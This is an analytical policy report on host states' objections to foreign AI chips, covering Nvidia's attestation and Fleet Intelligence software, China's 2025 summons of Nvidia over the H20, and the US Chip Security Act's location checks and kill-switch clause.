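# Foreign AI chips and the host state: objections to being watched and objections to being cut off

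## Being watched and being cut off: the two complaints

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, and a large data centre holds many thousands of them. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, and factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States make nearly all of them. A government that wants large amounts of AI computing on its own soil therefore usually has to buy from a foreign company. In this report, the host state is the country where the chips run. The supplier state is the country with legal power over the company that designs the chips or provides the services around them, usually the United States.

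Host governments have two objections to relying on foreign AI chips. The observation objection is that a foreign party can learn where the chips are, how their operators have configured them or what the operators use them for. The cut-off objection is that a foreign party can stop the chips or the services they need, or threaten to. Encrypting workloads can help only with the first objection, and stockpiling spare parts can help only with the second.

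Farrell and Newman (2019) made the same distinction for global networks in *Weaponised interdependence*. A state with legal authority over the hub of a network can use it to gather information (the panopticon effect) or to shut others out (the chokepoint effect). It may have one power without the other. In financial messaging, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions, the United States and its allies could do both, so long as they agreed. In internet communications, the United States could oblige the companies at the hub to hand over information without any ally's consent, but it lacked domestic institutions that would let it cut other states off. For AI chips, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly separated "visibility", which includes an international chip registry, from "enforcement",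 which includes remote enforcement through hardware.

### Export controls

Much of the friction comes from export controls, the rules by which a state decides who abroad may buy a sensitive product. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that BIS restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023, using performance thresholds to define which chips are covered, and that the controls also apply to the machines that make chips. Sellers need a licence to ship a covered chip to a restricted destination. Since 19 November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, companies have also needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre, anywhere, that supplies large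 amounts of computing to companies in countries that may not buy the chips themselves.

Rules of this kind apply at the moment of sale. As Ansari points out, they assume that someone can check afterwards who is using the chips and whether the chips have moved on through a third country, but the rules provide no way to do so. This has led to pressure for checks on hardware already abroad. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mostly rent out its GPUs (graphics processing units, its type of AI chip) to AI developers, must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which had been largely optional, lets an operator verify the identity and location of its GPUs for BIS audits. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, adds that Nvidia will send inspectors to check sites in person.

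### How a chip proves what it is

Fleet Intelligence relies in part on attestation, a signed report by which a chip proves facts about its identity, software or activity to another party. The party that checks the report is the verifier. The basic procedure, pieced together from Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* and the company's related documentation, runs like this:

1. The verifier sends the chip a challenge that contains a nonce, a random number it has not used before, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
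2. The chip takes measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) and its settings. It signs them, together with the nonce, with a private key. On Nvidia's H100 chip the signature traces back to keys that the company fused into the hardware at manufacture.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate, in which Nvidia vouches for the key, and follows the chain of certificates up to Nvidia's own root. It can also query a service, which Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes, for the real-time status of device certificates, since Nvidia can revoke them.
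4. The verifier compares the measurements with "golden" values. Nvidia generates these whenever it builds a driver or firmware and keeps them in its own repository. The verifier then signs a verdict.

None of these steps discloses the model or the data on the chip, but they do disclose other information. Nvidia states in the privacy notice for its remote attestation service that it collects IP addresses, which usually give a rough location, and the unique identity of each GPU. Fleet Intelligence sends much more because it is mainly a maintenance tool. Nvidia lists power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and faults, all streamed to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The company accurately describes this as machine telemetry only, but such telemetry can indicate what kind of work the chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that used similar signals (power draw, network bandwidth,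 processor utilisation and memory bandwidth) to distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Still, a host can reasonably worry that a foreign company could infer when a large training run is under way.

A verdict, on the other hand, stops nothing until some rule or device acts on it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the Internet Engineering Task Force's general account of remote attestation. It assigns the decision to a separate role, the relying party, which receives the verdict and applies its own policy. A bank's system might refuse to transact with a machine that fails, or a manufacturer's server might withhold the key to an encrypted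 AI model, but the failed machine goes on computing. Fleet Intelligence shows the result as a pass or fail on a dashboard, and the software on the operator's machines is read-only.

Birkholz and colleagues also describe a watchdog timer, sealed in protected hardware, that forces a reboot unless fresh attestation results keep arriving. It is meant to counter malware that blocks reboots to hold machines to ransom. But a chip with a similar timer, wired to halt instead of reboot, would stop if the supplier turned its verifier off. Attestation that uses zero-knowledge proofs or anonymous signatures can hide more from the verifier, but the chip would still stop when the results stopped arriving.

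### What the supplier still holds after the sale

Attestation is one of several links between a chip installed abroad and the company that designed it. The six most important links give the supplier quite different powers.

| Link | Can the supplier see? | Can it stop the chip? | Can it bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity keys | They let it recognise an individual chip, once the chip sends a signed message | Only where something rejects chips whose certificates it has revoked | A little |
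| Signed firmware | Not by itself; an update could add reporting | Not by itself; an update could add a limit | Yes: nobody else can sign a security fix |
| Drivers, the software through which a computer uses the chip | Not by themselves; an update could add reporting | An installed driver normally goes on working | Yes: new software often needs new drivers |
| Attestation service | Yes: network address, chip identity, state of the firmware | Only where something waits for the verdict | Some, if customers insist on attested chips |
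| Repairs | Some: serial numbers and fault records | No, though a fleet without spares shrinks | Yes, and more as the chips age |
| Next year's supply | Orders and licence applications show who is buying | No | Yes, the most |

Signed firmware deserves the closest look. A chip with secure boot, such as the H100, runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer. This protects the owner against tampering but also prevents the owner from writing a replacement. An update from the supplier could in principle add tracking or a shutdown function that the chip lacked when it was sold. An operator can decline the update, but would then miss the security fixes too.

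A host can reduce some of its dependence on the chip vendor. Nvidia's *Integration Options* compares three ways to run attestation: through Nvidia's cloud, with a verifier on the operator's own machine, or with Trust Outpost, a product that runs entirely on the operator's premises and needs no outside network. Trust Outpost keeps local copies of the golden values and certificate records, and Nvidia recommends it for sites with strict data-sovereignty rules. This answers most of the objection to being watched. However, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* states that access "requires appropriate agreements with NVIDIA", so the operator no longer reports to the company daily but still needs a contract with it.

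### Three ways to be cut off

The table's last two columns belong to a single objection, which has several forms. The crudest is remote disablement, in which a command from outside the data centre stops or slows a chip. Newspapers call the device that allows this a kill switch. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that such a switch can sit at many levels, from the power supply of one chip to a whole network, and that at each level an "intervention owner", who may not own the equipment, has technical control. It matters a great deal to a host state which country the intervention owner is in.

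Under expiry by default, a chip holds a cryptographic licence and slows or halts without any command if nobody renews the licence before it runs out. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU would fall to 1 per cent of its performance. A hostile government or a bankrupt supplier could cause this by letting the licence lapse.

Leverage is the power over a host state that comes from control of future chips, updates, repairs or services. It works slowly, but it exists today and requires no mechanism in the chip. Hardware shutdown is largely unavailable on AI chips, and Ansari rates it as still needing research and development. Ansari considers the main objection to it political, because a remote-disable authority would be a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would refuse to accept.

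### Sorting a complaint

Seeing and stopping combine in four ways:

- A foreign party can do both where a chip has "region locking", a proposed feature that checks the chip's location and disables it if the check fails.
- It can see without being able to stop through Fleet Intelligence, whose agent reports and cannot change settings.
- It can stop without seeing through an expiring licence, provided that the renewal carries no report on what the chip has done.
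- It can do neither where the chips run on an isolated network with attestation on the premises and no licence to renew. (The operator of that isolated network will still want new chips in three years' time.)

Two questions help classify a complaint. Would it survive if no information left the country, and would it survive if nobody abroad could stop the chips? If a cloud company objects to sending its GPUs' locations to California, and keeping the data at home would satisfy it, the objection is to observation. If a ministry fears that a licence will lapse, keeping data at home would not help but removing the licence requirement would, so the objection is to being cut off. A government may hold both objections. Its complaint would then survive either change alone, so the two changes have to be considered together. Any objection that remains is usually a matter of leverage, or of something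 that has little to do with the chips' design, such as a wish to favour domestic chipmakers. The questions apply only to what a government says and cannot establish its motives.

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, a scoring scheme for public bodies that buy cloud services, has levels that fit this sorting fairly well. At the "data sovereignty" level, the customer has full control of its data, including encryption, but if access to the underlying foreign technology were cut off, the service would keep running without updates or security patches. The next level requires a complete guarantee that operations will continue. The top level allows no critical dependence on suppliers outside the EU, and the Commission concedes that this is not a relevant standard today, given Europe's dependence on foreign chips and hardware. A provider could protect its customers from observation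 and most kinds of sudden cut-off and still be exposed to foreign leverage.

### Why the complaints run together

Governments and companies often make or deny the two complaints together, partly because the same technology can serve both purposes. The identity key that lets a chip sign a report of its location also lets a licence issuer grant permission to that chip alone, and the firmware channel that could deliver a monitoring feature could also deliver a limit. Even specialists find it hard to keep the two separate. Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and under verification he includes "remote attestation via cryptographic licensing", in which a chip degrades or halts when its certificate expires, although by the test above this is a power to stop the chip.

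Information also makes a cut-off easier to target. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing about AI accidents and misuse, note that anyone who orders a shutdown must first know where the problem originates and who controls the relevant switch. Similarly, a state that wants to disable the chips in one country but not those next door must know which chips are where. A host may therefore object to location checks because it fears a shutdown. This sounds like an objection to being watched, but it would disappear if nobody abroad could stop the chips.

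The word "backdoor" was central to China's 2025 summons of Nvidia over the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and an intruder could use it to copy data or to send a stop command. When Nvidia announced its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service in December 2025, it said its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Less than a year later, Nvidia made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, to prove where their chips are. The denial of hardware tracking may still be literally true, since Fleet Intelligence is software, but it offers little reassurance to a host state that objects to being located. As TechPowerUp reports it, the new requirement does not give Nvidia a way to switch the chips off.

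## China's 2025 summons of Nvidia over the H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to answer questions about the H20. Nvidia had designed this chip, a weaker version of the H100, to stay within American export limits. The US government still blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then relented in July, about two weeks before the summons. The CAC raised both objections, to being watched and to being cut off, in a single sentence of its notice.

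### The notice

The notice is short. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it has five parts:

1. Nvidia's chips have recently turned out to have serious security problems. (The CAC did not list any.)
2. American lawmakers have called for exported advanced chips to carry "tracking and location" functions. This was true: Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill on locating exported chips, in May.
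3. American AI experts have revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies are mature. The CAC named no expert and cited no publication.
4. The CAC is acting to protect the network and data security of Chinese users, under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.
5. Nvidia must explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents, or "proof materials" in the English of Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

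The CAC cited anonymous experts on technology that Nvidia could use, but its closing demand was about a chip that Nvidia had already sold. It offered nothing to show that the chip contained the technology. The experts were also its only source for the shutdown claim, since by its own account the lawmakers had asked only for tracking.

The laws fit the objection to being watched much better than the objection to being cut off. The articles that allow a summons, which Geopolitechs reproduces, cover "significant security risks" in networks, in data processing and in the processing of personal information. A chip that stops working leaks no data, so the data and personal information laws have little bearing on it. The Cybersecurity Law could apply more easily, because a network is insecure if someone abroad can halt its processors, even when no data leaves it. Ten days before the summons, the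 Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might control devices remotely, but its examples were forms of spying, namely switching on cameras and microphones and sending data home.

This is only weak evidence of what Beijing feared most, because the CAC enforces these laws and would probably have cited them whatever Beijing's worry was. The CAC also had a stronger tool that it did not use against Nvidia, a formal cybersecurity review. It had opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023, partly to secure the "supply chain" of critical infrastructure, a reason closer to the objection to being cut off. Micron failed the review that May, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. A summons is not a penalty. Geopolitechs puts the largest likely fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000, while Asia Times valued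 Nvidia's latest order for 300,000 H20s at about $3.6 billion.

### Where the claims came from

On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, made the case more fully in *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025). It named two American sources, and a reasonable guess is that the CAC had the same ones in mind.

One was Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who supported the Chip Security Act. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that Foster had said "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, a claim about what engineers could build.

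The other was a policy proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2024) wrote that much of the functionality needed for "on-chip governance", the use of mechanisms in the chip itself to enforce rules, was "already widely deployed", including on cutting-edge AI chips. The identity keys, signed firmware and attestation on the H100 are functions of this kind. An engineer could build a licence check from them, but none is a licence check itself. In Yuyuan Tantian's paraphrase, Nvidia's chips already had most of the functions and some were not yet activated, which makes the components sound like a finished control that only needs to be turned on.

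The account then described how a backdoor in the H20 might work:

- A circuit in the chip's power management could cut the supply, or push the voltage into an unstable range, once a timer or a temperature reading reached a preset value.
- The firmware that starts the chip could check its location or its authorisation, and refuse to start or run slowly if the check failed.
- An update to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, could carry an instruction that activates a backdoor. Such a backdoor could also copy files, log keystrokes and capture screens.

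*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) passed on the accusation, and the first reader to comment asked whether it was actually possible. It is, because a manufacturer could implement every mechanism described in Yuyuan Tantian's article. But neither that article nor the CAC's notice reported a test of an H20, a suspicious circuit or an unexplained signal.

One of its examples even counts against it. Yuyuan Tantian suggested that Nvidia could set chips for China to shut down after 500 hours of use. That is three weeks of continuous running. According to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024 alone. If those chips had contained such a timer, Chinese data centres would have gone dark long before August 2025. (Nvidia could have altered a later batch, but nobody offered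 evidence of that either.)

The tracking claim had more support. Some specialists told Asia Times that Nvidia could locate its chips through its existing management software, since each has a unique serial number. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May that finding chips after their sale was impossible, and Joseph Hoefer, a Washington government-relations strategist, called real-time tracking infeasible at scale. Fleet Intelligence now verifies where GPUs are, which undercuts those denials. However, an operator has to install that software, so it is not evidence that an H20 in 2025 reported its own position. "Mature" was a fair description of tracking technology in general, but not yet of remote shutdown, judging by Ansari's rating a year later.

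### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia answered on the day of the summons that its chips have no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them", a phrase that covers both objections. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

Without mentioning China or the H20, Reber argued against "pundits and policymakers" who want to require kill switches, and warned that the idea would damage America's economic and national security. The statement thus served both to reassure Beijing and to lobby Washington. Its technical argument is that a hard-wired control is a single point of failure, because an attacker who gains access to it can use it and the chip's owner cannot remove it. Reber compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He exempted optional software that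 the user controls, such as "find my phone". Fleet Intelligence fits that exemption less well since it became compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. *NVIDIA's H20 Chips and China* (Nelika, 2025) explains that each chip contained an 80-bit key burned in at the factory. Under the government's scheme, a copy was kept in escrow so that officials with clearance could decrypt the calls. Researchers found flaws in the chip, users distrusted it, and the programme ended in 1996. Reber draws the lesson that built-in access weakens security for everyone.

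Clipper is a good precedent for the spyware part of his denial but a looser one for the kill switch, because it let officials listen to a call but not disable the telephone. It was also a public programme, so its failure shows what happens when a government announces a backdoor and customers can refuse it. Yuyuan Tantian told the same story but drew the opposite lesson, that Washington had learned to be discreet, and neither lesson helps establish what is inside an H20.

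### Proving that there is no switch

The day after the summons, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?". It called for "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. China Media Project noted that many foreign outlets reported this as a challenge from the newspaper itself. Nelika points out that the commentary ran on the paper's WeChat account, not in print. Neither the commentary nor the CAC's notice specified what a convincing proof would contain, and it is hard to think of one.

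A single demonstration can prove that a switch exists, but testing cannot prove that there is none, because the seller would have to rule out every signal, date and operating condition that might trigger one. If the trigger were a secret 128-bit number hidden in ordinary data, there would be 2^128 possible numbers, about 3.4 × 10^38. A laboratory that tried a billion of them every second would need around 10^22 years to try them all.

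Nvidia could instead open its circuit designs and source code to inspectors, if it and the US government were willing to show China how its AI chips work. The inspectors would then have to confirm that the factory had built that design and added nothing else. Zhou Hongyi, chair of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, has warned that someone could implant malicious code while a chip is being made, packaged or tested. A laboratory can take a chip apart layer by layer and compare it with the drawings, but this destroys the chip and reveals little about other chips.

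Even a perfect inspection would go out of date with Nvidia's next firmware update. A company can also sell a chip with an accidental flaw that works as a backdoor, even if it honestly denies having built one. Nelika mentions a processor flaw, listed in June 2025, that let an attacker with administrator rights load harmful code into the chip.

A seller can make a switch look unlikely. Years of trouble-free operation are some evidence against one, as with the imaginary 500-hour timer, and so are the seller's incentives. The commentators quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), including Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, expected a confirmed backdoor to severely damage Nvidia's business worldwide. This is a better reason for doubt than Nelika's, which is that a backdoor would be self-defeating because Nvidia had agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of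 its revenue from these sales. A government might well want both the money and the switch. The buyer can also reduce the risk by running the chips on an isolated network that no outside command can reach, although a timer or an expiring licence would still work there. Reber commends "independent validation" in the statement but does not name a validator.

All this could support a judgement that a kill switch is improbable, but it cannot give a state certainty. A regulator that demands proof without saying what would count as proof can keep the matter open for as long as it likes.

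### From discouragement to import licences

Chinese authorities acted without waiting for proof. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that they had sent notices to a range of firms over several weeks discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, said it had enough GPUs and no plans to buy H20s. Later that month, according to Nelika, Nvidia told its suppliers Amkor and Samsung to stop work on the chip.

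On 13 January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule permitting sales to China of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip than the H20. Washington imposed a 25 per cent import tariff a day later. According to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), the rule and the tariff together act as an export fee on chips bound for China. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 under import licences that China grants case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The US is thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the Chinese mainland.

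Although an import licence doesn't show that an H200 has no kill switch, it lets Beijing decide how much of the country's computing depends on Nvidia, and therefore how much damage a kill switch or a new American export ban could do.

### Security or industrial policy

The obvious rival explanation is that China raised security concerns as a respectable way to promote its own chips. The timing fits, since American officials had just said publicly that selling the H20 would help to curb the growth of Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, and Nvidia had a very large order on its way. The Ministry of State Security's July warning had already recommended domestic chips for sensitive posts. After calling the H20 unsafe, Yuyuan Tantian also complained that it had only about 20 per cent of the H100's computing power and that its energy efficiency, at 0.37 trillion operations a second per watt, fell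 short of a Chinese standard of 0.5. These complaints would be odd if it really believed the Americans could turn the chip off.

ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news from Georgetown University, includes a report of 27 August that revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese maker of AI chips, had risen by more than 4,000 per cent. This shows that the domestic industry had a great deal to gain. But the report came out less than four weeks after the summons, so most of the growth must have come earlier, and the American ban on the H20 in April is a likelier cause than the summons. Such a large rise also implies that revenue started very low, and it does not show Cambricon's share of the market.

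The H200 licences are stronger evidence. The H200 and the H20 belong to the same generation of Nvidia designs and fall under the same American jurisdiction, so if a hidden switch was a good reason to avoid the H20, it was an equally good reason to avoid the H200. Wang Xinxi, a Chinese technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, argued that Huawei's Ascend 910B already surpassed the H20 in computing power and that Chinese firms bought the H20 for its memory bandwidth and for CUDA. CNAS, by contrast, judged the H200 a significant step up from anything China could obtain at home. A government building up its own chip industry would discourage the chip that domestic makers could replace and admit limited numbers of the one they could not.

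A government that feared being cut off would also do the same. The US had banned H20 sales to China in April and allowed them again in July, which showed that it could cut off supply without a kill switch in the chip. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the Trump administration's aim as keeping China "hooked" on American AI technology. A domestic chip industry is the most thorough protection available against a supplier with that aim. China would therefore behave in much the same way whether it wanted to promote its own industry or feared US leverage, and the record does not distinguish between the two motives. The record does count against the narrower claim that Chinese officials had found, or seriously expected to find, a backdoor in the H20.

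Under the two-question test, the CAC's notice raised both objections. The complaint about tracking would fall away if no information could leave China, and the complaint about remote shutdown would fall away if nobody abroad could stop the chips, but neither condition alone would resolve both. The laws the CAC cited put more weight on observation, while Yuyuan Tantian gave more space to shutdown. Even if Nvidia could guarantee both conditions, the advice to use domestic chips in sensitive work and the import licences would probably remain, because Washington could still block future sales to China.

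## The US Chip Security Act: location checks without a shutdown power

When the CAC summoned Nvidia in July 2025, the main tracking proposal in the US Congress was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members led by Bill Huizenga had introduced that May. The bill aims to catch smugglers who move American AI chips to China through other countries. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether an advanced chip sold abroad has ended up where it should not be. Since July 2025 the text has also included a clause about kill switches. The bill thus tries to let the supplier state track the chips without requiring a way to shut them down.

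The bill was not yet law on 3 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A news report of 15 July, reproduced by Senator Jim Banks's office as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), said the main package of Senate amendments would include it. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate version that Cooper and Burke (2026) compared with it in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* was still a committee's. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed several chip measures that lawmakers wanted in the final defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses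 Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Four versions of the text

The bill has changed a good deal since its first version. The original text is in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), and the first major revision is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft dated 15 July. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the main passages of the version the committee approved in March 2026. The latest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered for the House defence bill at the end of June.

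| | May 2025 | July 2025 draft | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What a check must establish | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern" | As in March, so far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Permitted mechanisms | No list | Audits, company certifications, pings, others | Audits, pings and other options | Audits, company attestations, pings, others |
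| Reports to Commerce | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | As in May | Commerce's rule must include a duty to report failed checks | Commerce's rule may include that duty |
| Clause on kill switches | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The May 2025 text did order Commerce to study, within a year, "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, along with "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing. If the Secretary of Commerce judged any of these methods appropriate, the department had two years to require it for exported chips. One permitted purpose was "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary chose.

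The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* concluded from this that American manufacturers would in effect install a kill switch, and warned of a risk to life if the chips served health care or critical infrastructure. The bill did not go that far, because Commerce could have studied the idea and dropped it. But few steps separated a study from a requirement, and a host state would have had no say in the decision.

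The July draft is a marked-up copy in which deleted and new words run together, but it appears to strike out both studies. Neither is in the June 2026 text. Commerce would still have to examine "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, so it could study a shutdown mechanism. The draft contained the clause on kill switches two weeks before the CAC complained about "remote shutdown", although the draft may not have circulated outside Congress by then.

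Under company attestation, one of the permitted mechanisms, a company headquartered in the United States or one of its subsidiaries periodically confirms that no chip is missing. (Commerce may also accept confirmation from another body it considers reliable.) This looks like the least intrusive mechanism, since no inspector visits and the chip sends no signal. In return, the American company must keep continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. For a host that fears being cut off, this is the worst of the permitted options, because a company that operates the machines can turn them off. It needs no special device to do so, so a clause about kill switches does not affect this power.

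The June text makes one concession to host governments. Commerce would have to explain how its rules can work in countries whose laws require data to stay in the country or protect privacy, and allow flexibility where those laws call for it. This addresses part of the objection to being watched, but the text has no comparable provision to address the fear of being cut off.

### What the kill-switch clause does

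Supporters describe the clause as a ban. The AI safety lobbying group CAIS Action Fund claims in *The Chip Security Act*, its rebuttal of criticisms, that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged members to vote yes in March, describes a rule ensuring that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function.

Both go too far. The June text begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", followed by a list. The first item is to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a chip refuse to work outside an approved area.) The clause therefore means that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce from requiring one. It also does not stop Nvidia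 from installing one itself.

Commerce could arguably use the bill's other powers to require a kill switch, because it may require "enhanced" mechanisms after its later assessments and the definition of a security mechanism is open-ended. The argument against this is somewhat stronger. The whole scheme concerns checking whether a chip has been diverted, which a kill switch does not do, and a court might well take the clause as a sign that Congress did not want this law used to require one.

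But Commerce may not need this law to require a shutdown device. Another item on the same list preserves the department's enforcement authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export licences described earlier, and Commerce can attach conditions to those licences. The Chip Security Act would leave open the legal question of whether a shutdown device could be one of those conditions.

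A later Congress could also go further, and one of the bill's own sponsors wants it to. In 2025 Bill Foster, the congressman whom Yuyuan Tantian named, was planning a bill under which regulators would track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored, requires only the tracking. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill the following year, under which a chip would need a valid licence before it could connect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), a summary of his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. A host state therefore has some grounds for regarding location checks as a first step towards a shutdown power.

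### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs it with its identity key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. If the round trip takes time t, and the signal travels no faster than v, then the distance d between the chip and the server obeys

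d ≤ v × t / 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal has to go out and come back. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km of the server. A cautious verifier would assume the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, in case part of the route runs by radio, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

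If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out the Chinese mainland on either assumption, because the mainland is more than 2,000 km away. The chip could still be in Malaysia or parts of Indonesia rather than Singapore. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, nearly the area of India. Adding servers elsewhere narrows the possibilities, since the chip has to lie inside all the circles.

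The method can prove that a chip is near but not that it is far away. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem more distant, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner. Delays can also have innocent causes, such as indirect cable routes, router queues and the time the chip takes to sign its reply. If a chip in Singapore takes 40 milliseconds to answer the local server, the reply shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km, a range that includes Hong Kong and Shanghai. A slow reply therefore doesn't rule out smuggling, but it isn't evidence of it either.

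Someone faking a chip's location would have to copy its secret key. A machine in Singapore with the key could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A relay computer beside the landmark server would fail without the key, because it would have to forward each nonce to the distant chip for signing, and the server would measure the extra delay.

Each successful check reveals the chip's identity, the network address it replied from and a rough distance, and shows that the chip was switched on. A long series of checks would show when it goes offline. The checks don't reveal the model, the data, the customer or the kind of work in progress. Fleet Intelligence's telemetry might reveal the kind of work. The checks also don't detect a Chinese company renting GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, because the chips have not moved.

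Operators that keep their chips on an isolated network cannot use the method, because the chips cannot respond to a server outside that network. Under the Act, these hosts would need Commerce's agreement to rely on inspectors or an American attestation instead.

### Inspections, pings and Nvidia's own software

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that pings would be the most cost-effective way to track chips, according to Bot Mutiny. This is plausible because inspections need people, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of BIS as "extremely constrained". Pings need a few servers and can run every day. Rehman also points out that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, so a site with something to hide could learn the date of an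 inspection and move the evidence. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, would prefer random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections.

The ranking may be different for the host. A ping gives a foreign party a chip's approximate location, whereas an inspector sees inside the building. But a government may find an occasional visitor easier to accept than a permanent signal to a foreign server, particularly if its own officials can accompany the visitor.

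Opponents of the bill have doubted whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview published on 12 November, Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his recollection.

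Nvidia's public statements about its own software had been more guarded. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it confirmed that the tool could indicate which country chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Asked again in October 2026, Nvidia replied that the diversion of American products was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing China already had.

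Eighteen days after the Foster interview came out, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. This makes Foster's account considerably easier to believe but does not fully confirm it, because software that helps an honest operator through an audit is easier to build than a check that a dishonest operator cannot defeat. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary supporting the bill, Dorsey (2026) cites a demonstration of the timing method on Nvidia's H100. The demonstration is better evidence against the objection that the method is untested than against doubts about running it across millions of chips.

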